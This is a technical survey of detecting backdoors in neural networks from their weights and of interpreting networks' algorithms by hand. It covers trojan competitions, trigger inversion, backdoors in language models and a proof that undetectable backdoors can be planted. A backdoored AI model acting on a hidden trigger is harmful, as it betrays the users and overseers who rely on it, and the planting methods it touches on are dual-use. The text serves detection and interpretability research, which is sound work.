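Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that the backdoored ResNets from round 11 did not have larger weights than the clean ones, even though a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average norms of the two groups overlapped so much that classifying by them gave 50% accuracy. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) given the norm of every weight tensor separately reached 64%, so the norms did contain information about backdoors, although the researchers had no good explanation for this.

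A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), including Michael Mahoney, took this approach much further. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, they computed several norms, the singular values, the rank, and summary statistics like those Unterthiner and colleagues used. They also computed the "stable rank", which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 2 and 1 has rank 2 but a stable rank of only 1.25, because one direction is stronger than the other. The team then trained an ensemble of decision trees on these features to separate clean from backdoored networks.

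The backdoor detector's AUC was 0.99 on the first round of malware detectors, but 0.75 on a round of object detectors and 0.72 on the third malware round. In that third round, its cross-entropy (the average of −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer) was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering "50%". Its ranking of the networks was still somewhat informative, but its cross-entropy was high because it gave very high probabilities to some wrong answers.

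### Logistic regression on the weights

Huster and colleagues tried something simpler. They listed all the weights of a network and trained a linear classifier on these lists, in the same way that a linear probe learns from activations. This requires networks with the same architecture, and there are usually far more weights than networks to learn from, so the researchers first reduced the number of weights:

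1. They trained a separate classifier on each weight tensor and kept the 25 tensors that best distinguished backdoored from clean networks in held-out data.
2. For each remaining weight, they calculated the AUC of a detector that uses only that weight, and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUC was furthest from 0.5.
3. They trained the final classifier on those 1,000 numbers.

When the networks were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, the researchers also subtracted that model's weights from each network's. For example, if a pretrained weight of 0.500 becomes 0.503 in one network and 0.497 in another, subtraction leaves 0.003 and −0.003. As with MVProbe, the subtraction adds no information by itself, but it worked well combined with dividing each tensor by its standard deviation. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

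The table compares the AUC of the two detectors with that of the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the public leaderboard. A dash means no score is available.

| Round | Task | ICSI statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | – | – |
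| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agents I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated agents II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | – | – |

The linear classifier's results are impressive because its designers used the same method in every round, while the competing teams generally tailored theirs. But in round 13 the classifier did no better than guessing. The hidden networks in that round came from a different distribution than the published ones and had different triggers, so the weights that had separated the published networks did not separate the hidden ones.

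A new trigger alone doesn't necessarily cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images with two kinds of trigger, developed a detector on one kind and tested it on the other. The detector's AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with the sorting step described below. Round 13 was probably harder because more things changed at once. Reese and colleagues note that it involved several datasets and architectures, while round 10, where the linear classifier did well, used one dataset and two architectures.

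The classifier also needs many examples, typically about 50 networks of the same architecture. Round 9 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting detectors performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added networks from the test set, which the organisers had since released, the average AUC on the holdout set was 0.77.

### Sorting the weights

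A linear classifier on raw weights relies on, say, the 500th weight playing a similar role in every network. This can fail when the networks don't share a starting point, as in Horwitz and colleagues' experiment with small ResNets.

Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the values in each weight tensor from smallest to largest. Sorting changes the XOR network's outgoing weights from (1, −2) to (−2, 1). If the two neurons swap places, the outgoing weights are already (−2, 1), so sorting gives the same list. After sorting, the 500th number in a tensor is its 500th-smallest weight, which can be compared across networks regardless of the order of their neurons.

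Sorting the weights keeps every value but discards its position, so, like the layer statistics, it can't reveal changes in how the weights are arranged. It also doesn't remove the rescaling symmetry.

The next table shows the AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows are from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition whose networks all started from random weights. The last three are from TrojAI's round 11, where the networks were fine-tuned copies of pretrained models.

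| Networks | Starting weights | Raw | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

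The researchers think that sorting hurts fine-tuned networks because they share a starting point and so represent things in the same places, which makes the positions informative. Without a shared starting point, the positions mostly add noise.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is more mixed than the table shows. The labels for the challenge's hidden networks weren't public, so the first four rows come from published networks that the researchers had held out. On the hidden networks of round 11, the detector scored 0.99 with or without sorting. The clearest loss on hidden networks was in round 15, where sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Raw weights also sometimes worked well for networks with random starts, on CIFAR-100 and in round 14. This may be because input channels and output classes have a fixed order in every network, so some weights correspond even when the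 hidden neurons don't.

A team at SRI International instead built a metanetwork whose output doesn't depend on the order of neurons. On the PDF malware detectors of round 12, it reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights and 0.67 from histograms of weights and eigenvalues. ICSI's statistics reached 0.99 in the same round, so ignoring neuron order was evidently not enough to make a good backdoor detector. The raw-weight version also needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights didn't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

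### Larger networks

For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, ICSI's detector became less accurate as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a small network requires fairly large changes to individual weights, while in a large network many small changes can add up to the same effect.

They also warn that other things change with size. A larger network provides more features, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and these take a lot of computation to produce. Part of the decline may therefore be due to too few training examples, which one could fix by training more networks. The networks also differ in architecture, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNets than in VGG networks of any size.

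Detection may also depend less on a network's absolute size than on how much of its capacity the task requires. In the table above, the sorted detector did better on ResNet-18s than on the small MNIST networks. Recognising digits is easy, so even a small network may have spare capacity. Huster and colleagues offer a similar explanation for round 9, where backdoors in question-answering models were harder to detect in RoBERTa than in the smaller DistilBERT and Electra. If they are right, using networks no larger than the task requires would make tampering easier to detect.

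### Searching for the trigger instead

The other main approach in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which means reconstructing the trigger. The detector uses the network's gradients to search for a small change to clean inputs, such as a patch, that makes the network classify inputs from one class as another. If one small patch has this effect on nearly all the inputs, the network probably has a backdoor.

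This can be very slow, because the detector may have to search every combination of original and target class. Older methods took an average of 50 hours for one object detector from round 10, where the time limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University, cut this to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising candidates. A trained weight detector only has to extract the features and classify them once.

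In round 10, trigger inversion and the linear weight classifier both had an AUC of 0.96. In round 11, the weight classifier scored 0.99 and trigger inversion 0.86. In round 13, the trigger inversion method ODSCAN scored 0.93, while the linear classifier failed. Trigger inversion was less affected by the unfamiliar networks in that round because it searches for the backdoor behaviour directly instead of learning from examples what a backdoored network's weights look like. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially in later rounds with larger models.

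Trigger inversion also provides better evidence, because anyone can test the reconstructed trigger on new images, whereas a weight detector only gives a probability that the model has a backdoor. However, trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can fail if the search is set up for the wrong kind of trigger. The report suggests using weight detectors for quick screening and trigger inversion to check the models they flag.

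### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a patch that works as a trigger on a network nobody has tampered with. Ordinary training can teach a network shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call these shortcuts "natural trojans" or "natural vulnerabilities".

The researchers tested how serious the problem was by optimising patches against both the clean and the backdoored networks of round 11. Sometimes the search rediscovered a planted backdoor. Among patches that fooled a backdoored network on more than 80% of images from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. Apart from these cases, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. The remaining patches were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. Plain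 black patches and random noise were generally less effective than optimised patches, so the networks weren't reacting only to the presence of a patch.

The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities had probably not distorted the scores in that round. But in other rounds, many detectors wrongly flagged the same clean networks. Some had received unusually strong training against adversarial examples, or came disproportionately from one dataset. The researchers didn't establish whether either factor caused the false alarms.

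Natural trojans also show that "backdoor" can mean either a trigger that somebody planted during training or any small change to the input that reliably causes a particular error. TrojAI's labels record whether somebody planted a trigger, so a detector trained on them learns to predict that. Trigger inversion searches for the input change instead. If a weight detector called a network with a strong natural trojan clean, it would be correct according to its training labels, even though the network is unsafe in the second sense.

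### Detectors that need no labelled networks

Someone who downloads a single classifier usually doesn't have 50 similar networks with known labels. A method from the University of California, San Diego, avoids the need for them by examining only the final layer. If a trigger sends any image to one target class, the network must assign a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. When the features come from ReLUs, and so are never negative, the target class tends to have unusually large positive weights. The method adds up each class's weights and tests whether one sum is an outlier. Unlike most of the other weight features, this sum comes with an explanation of why it should reveal a backdoor. The method applies mainly to backdoors that affect all classes, and labelled networks still help in choosing a threshold.

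Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that any single statistic of this kind is unreliable because different attacks change different weights. Their detector, HTell, feeds random numbers into the network's last layers in place of real features and checks whether one class gets unusually strong responses. The two methods are closely related. If HTell probes a single linear layer with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a class's average score is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. HTell can also use other aspects of the responses and probe several layers together.

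HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors in a test on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, covering 21 kinds of attack, and raised false alarms on 2.11% of the clean networks. It took about 13 milliseconds per network. These are excellent results, though Yu and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. At these rates, if one in a thousand networks on a sharing site had a backdoor, HTell would flag about 21 clean networks for every backdoored one, so users would need a second test.

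*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) detects backdoors without using the weights. It needs only a few clean inputs and the ability to run the model. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes small changes, mostly keeping those that fool the model more often, but occasionally accepting a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. The researchers report almost perfect detection across many attacks, but the user has to specify the general types of trigger to search for, such as patches or image filters. Given these results, a detector that reads the weights has to offer something that access to the model's outputs can't, such as speed or the ability to find types of trigger that nobody thought to search for.

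### Language models

In TrojAI's first round with large language models, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, but the test set had only 12 models and the backdoors were easy to find. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and a model given the first word of one would often complete the rest. Both teams exploited this by looking for text to which the model assigned suspiciously high probabilities, so neither result came from classifying weights. The organisers published only 12 models for training, far fewer than the roughly 50 that Huster and colleagues' classifier typically needs.

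The programme's overall conclusion about language models is pessimistic. Reese and colleagues call them a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. Linear probes on activations detected some backdoors in language models, but their performance depended on how the backdoor was inserted. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how these methods would work on much larger ones.

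### Backdoors that no efficient method can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can find.

The theorem is about backdoors deliberately designed to be undetectable. It doesn't imply that most backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many that weren't. It also doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour, or whether people can understand the weights of a network that nobody has tampered with. People who trained a network themselves on data they trust have no new reason to suspect it.

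The theorem rules out an efficient test that could certify any network from an untrusted source as free of backdoors. A good score from a detector makes the kinds of backdoor it can recognise less likely, but even an honest supplier can't use it to prove that a network is clean. An alternative is to try to remove backdoors without detecting them first. Reese and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that this might be feasible, but they know of no removal method that can guarantee that nothing remains.

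## Working out a classifier's algorithm by hand from its weights

To explain how a backdoored network turns a trigger into a wrong answer, someone has to trace the computation through its weights, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their tiny symmetry detector. Backdoor detectors that classify weights don't provide this explanation. In a larger network, most weights connect one hidden neuron to another, and a weight of 0.8 means little until one knows what both neurons respond to. Some researchers have worked this out in ordinary networks, while others have trained networks with unusual architectures or constraints that make the weights easier to read.

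### Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying it neuron by neuron and weight by weight. Their best-known example is ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

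The evidence that these neurons detect curves came from running the network. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) optimised images to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and always got curves. One of them sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels largely matched how strongly one of the neurons responded. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. They had expected to study the whole family of neurons in a week, but it took months.

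Once the researchers knew what the neurons respond to, they could interpret the weights between them. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe how to display these grids. They draw the weights between an input neuron and an output neuron as a picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. Next to the grid they show, for each neuron, an image optimised to activate it. They compare these images to the variable names a programmer makes up when working out what a compiled program does.

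The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, in which the large positive weights trace a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they suppress the later neuron. For a later neuron that responds most strongly to a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

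The researchers must compute these 5 × 5 grids from two sets of weights. InceptionV1 first compresses a layer's output into fewer channels and then applies the 5 × 5 filter, so they multiply the two sets together and ignore the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues warn that such "expanded weights" can mislead. In the earlier network that computes XOR as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ignoring the ReLUs makes the two terms cancel, so both inputs get an expanded weight of 0 even though the output depends on both. The same thing happens in InceptionV1 with neurons that detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture. Fine texture on a given side excites them in one case and inhibits them in the other, so its expanded weight is close to zero.

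In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's curve neurons by setting the weights of a new network by hand to implement it. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations.

Producing working curve detectors from the description is better evidence for it than its plausibility, because a description missing an important step would probably have failed. But tests on drawn curves cover only the behaviour the researchers had set out to explain. The original neurons also have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand. Voss and colleagues don't know how much of the explanation lies in these weights, and suspect it could be a lot.

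### Neurons with several meanings

The method depends on each neuron having one meaning, but many neurons in InceptionV1 have several. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues explain that these "polysemantic" neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection links 25 pairs of meanings. Its weight may be useful for one pair and an unwanted side effect for the other 24, and a reader can't tell which pair is the useful one from the weight alone.

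"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives an example of how neurons that respond to several unrelated things arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is called superposition, and it works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

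Researchers have since tried to separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons with sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find curve detectors that the search through single neurons had missed, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But a sparse autoencoder learns from activations, so the reading depends more on which images researchers ran through the network. Even for the original ten neurons, researchers could learn from the weights only how the network builds one curve detector from others.

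### Addition on a circle

Interpreting weights is easier when the inputs and outputs have known meanings and the task has a simple mathematical structure, as in modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p, so this is a classification task with p classes. Clocks add hours in a similar way, since 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each number has its own input weights, as each person did in the family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues.

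One way to solve it is to give each class c the logit

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is a whole number called the frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, then a + b − c must itself be a multiple of p. Exactly one class between 0 and p − 1 satisfies this, and it is the correct remainder.

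If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the correct class is 8 mod 7 = 1. For c = 1, the angle is 2πk·7/7, which is k full turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The table gives the logits of all seven classes for three frequencies.

| Class c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
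| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With a single frequency, the correct class leads by 0.38. With all three, the waves add up at the correct class and cancel elsewhere, so the lead grows to 3.5. Using several frequencies matters more when p is larger. If p is 113, a single frequency gives the closest wrong classes a logit of 0.998, so the correct class leads by only 0.002.

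A network can compute these logits with ordinary weights. Writing ω for 2πk/p, two identities from school trigonometry give

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))·cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))·sin(ωc)

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

and sin(ω(a + b)) has a similar formula. The input weights can store cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for every number, which places the numbers around a circle. The output weights can store cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) for every class. Only the multiplication in the middle is left to the hidden layers.

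### The evidence in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a small transformer trained with p = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs, and began to answer almost all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

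Nanda and colleagues got some of their evidence directly from the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable strength, whereas random weights would have spread over all of them. Later parts of the network used five of the six (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 logits had the same structure. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, matched these weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their total size.

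The weights show that the network places numbers on five circles and reads its answers off circles of the same frequencies. It is harder to see from the weights that the layers in between multiply sines and cosines, because the attention heads and ReLUs complicate the formulas. For this step, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on all the pairs. They combined the neurons' activations using the ten output directions, and the results matched cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), which explained more than 90% of the variance in each case. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

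They also changed the network's computation to test whether it relied on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss (the error that training minimises) much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Removing the ten output directions from the activations made the network perform worse than guessing evenly among the 113 classes. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so these tests covered all of them, which is almost never possible with a practical classifier.

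Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a network simple enough for the whole calculation to be done on paper. It has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Gromov gave each hidden neuron a frequency and three phases, which shift its waves sideways. The neuron's weight on the first number a is cos(ωa + φ₁), its weight on the second number b is cos(ωb + φ₂), and its outgoing weight to class c is cos(ωc + φ₃). On the input (a, b) the neuron computes

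(cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂))²

Multiplying out the square gives the term 2·cos(ωa + φ₁)·cos(ωb + φ₂), which equals

cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

So squaring does the multiplication that the algorithm needs. When the outgoing weight multiplies the wave in a + b, one of the results is

½·cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, the phases drop out of this term, and all the neurons contribute to the same peak at the correct class. Every other term keeps a phase that differs from neuron to neuron. If the phases are otherwise random and the layer is wide enough, those terms nearly cancel.

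This derivation proves that a network with such weights can add. It also predicts that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ should be close to zero in each neuron of a trained network, which anyone can check without running the network. Gromov trained networks with two different optimizers, and with both, the values clustered strongly around zero. The trained networks were somewhat better than the formula because training had adjusted the phases to cancel the unwanted terms more completely than random phases do. Of the cases discussed here, this is the closest to a full explanation from weights alone, but its scope is narrow. The same architecture can learn modular multiplication, and Gromov had no formula for those weights.

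### Another algorithm for the same task

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that circles in the input and output weights recur across many studies of modular addition. But networks can use the circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and its behaviour fitted the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other had constant attention, which gave the two numbers fixed weights regardless of the input. It also arranged the numbers on circles, but then followed a different procedure, the Pizza.

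The Pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same remainder therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer by working out which line a midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires something like an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs, instead of a multiplication. The logits become

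|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the two algorithms' outputs differ. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The Clock gives the correct class a logit of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are narrow and easy to confuse.

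Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's errors also fitted the Pizza formula. With only its strongest circle left, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, which are weak at different values of this difference, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

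The two networks use different algorithms, but both have circles in their input weights, so someone who looked only at those weights might conclude that they worked the same way. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by examining logits and gradients, which required running the networks. They also trained networks with intermediate strengths of attention and different widths, and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned solutions without circles.

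How different the two algorithms are depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for identifying a number from several pieces of partial information. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks trained on this task tend to produce logits with the same overall geometry, and that their hidden layers differ because the first layer aligns the phases of the two inputs differently. Even if both arguments are right, the distinction is still useful, because one needs to know whether a damaged or undersized network averages or multiplies to predict which sums it will get wrong.

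### Bilinear layers

Much of the difficulty in these examples comes from the ReLUs, which prevent one from simply multiplying the weights of successive layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace them with a kind of layer that is still nonlinear but easy to analyse. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, w and v, and its activation is the product (w·x)(v·x). If neuron j has the outgoing weight uⱼ to some class, the logit of that class is

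Σⱼ uⱼ (wⱼ·x)(vⱼ·x) = Σⱼ uⱼ xᵀwⱼvⱼᵀx = xᵀ(Σⱼ uⱼ wⱼvⱼᵀ)x = xᵀBx

The matrix B combines all the weights that affect this class. Its entry in row 2, column 5 is the weight on the product of the second and fifth inputs in the class's logit. Since x₂x₅ and x₅x₂ are the same number, one can replace this entry and the one in row 5, column 2 with their average. Doing this for every such pair makes B symmetric without changing any logit.

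A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips. If eᵢ are these directions, each of length 1, and λᵢ are the stretching factors (the eigenvalues), then

xᵀBx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)²

The logit is a sum of contributions, one per eigenvector. An input that resembles an eigenvector with a large-magnitude eigenvalue raises the logit if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. An input that resembles the negative of the eigenvector has the same effect, because each contribution depends on the square of the input's dot product with the eigenvector.

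A bilinear layer can compute XOR with one neuron, (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂). The rows of its matrix B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 2, and (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0. Without running the network, one can conclude that the output depends on how much the inputs differ, that it doesn't matter which one is larger, and that their sum has no effect.

B also avoids the symmetry problem, because it doesn't change when the neurons are reordered or when w is tripled and v is divided by three. Two bilinear layers that give a class the same logit on every input must have the same symmetric B, so B meets Petzka and colleagues' standard for a property of the function. However, B contains no information about how the computation is split among individual neurons, so its eigenvectors describe what the layer computes more than how it computes it.

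### What the eigenvectors show on digits

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and turned the eigenvectors for each digit into images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but one responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a flat stroke. On images of clothing, the eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

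These pictures account for most of what the networks do. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar in networks trained from different random starts, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

Some eigenvectors revealed faults in networks trained without protection against overfitting. They had large weights on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. From the weights alone, one would predict that marks near the edge could fool an unprotected network. Pearce and colleagues tested this by constructing a faint pattern from the eigenvectors and adding it only to outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. The pattern caused more misclassifications than scrambled versions of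 it did.

They made similar patterns for a network trained with noise, again without running it or optimising anything. A pattern that copied an eigenvector could also activate other digits' eigenvectors, so they calculated one that overlaps with only one eigenvector in the set. Patterns aimed at the digit 3 lowered accuracy and made the network classify more images as 3, although the patterns don't look like a 3. These tests are useful by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues because they check predictions about unusual inputs.

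Another test used a puzzle that Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers, which was to find the secret rule a network used to sort digit images into two classes. The rule labelled an image "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the puzzle for the original network, but they needed the training data, a hint and much ingenuity. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and computed B for the difference between the two logits. B had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was an image of the secret 1.

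This result is impressive, but the rule suits the method unusually well. A squared term gives the same value for a pattern and its negative, so one eigenvector is enough to express "this picture or its opposite". The method also doesn't apply to the network in the original puzzle, which isn't bilinear.

In language models, the method depends more on data. A deep network's intermediate layers have no labelled classes, so someone has to choose which output directions to analyse. Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of a six-layer language model, which was itself trained on children's stories. One feature activates after a negation such as "not" if the text would otherwise lead to a negative word, and it makes positive words like "good" more likely. Judging from the weights, the feature needs both a negation and a negative sentiment to activate,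 like a logical AND.

The feature's eigenvalues fit the reading that it computes an AND. The simplest AND is the product x₁x₂, whose matrix B has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, ½ for (1, 1)/√2 and −½ for (1, −1)/√2. If only one input is present, their contributions cancel. The language model feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. But an approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, so the other eigenvectors also matter. The researchers picked this example by hand.

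### Networks with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks readable by limiting how many connections they have. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

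These models classify text by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, with one class for each possible token. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that offer a choice between two tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same level of performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

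The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. A neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses both. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, choosing which ones by matching a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. The first neuron supplies the key, so the head attends to the opening mark, and the second supplies the information to copy, which is the type of mark. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think one could have understood the circuit without examples of the task.

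Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the preceding tokens, and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. This is less reliable than counting because other tokens dilute the average. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 and other tokens add 0. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if there are unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text, for example in a comment.

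Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions on the sparse model. They had found the weakness by studying that model, but making a list longer also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that reading a mechanism can reveal failures that ordinary testing might miss, although someone who thought to test long lists could have found this one without looking inside the model.

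Besides reading the weights, Gao and colleagues used examples of each task to find its circuit and ran experiments on activations to check what the parts did. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace that circuit without task examples.

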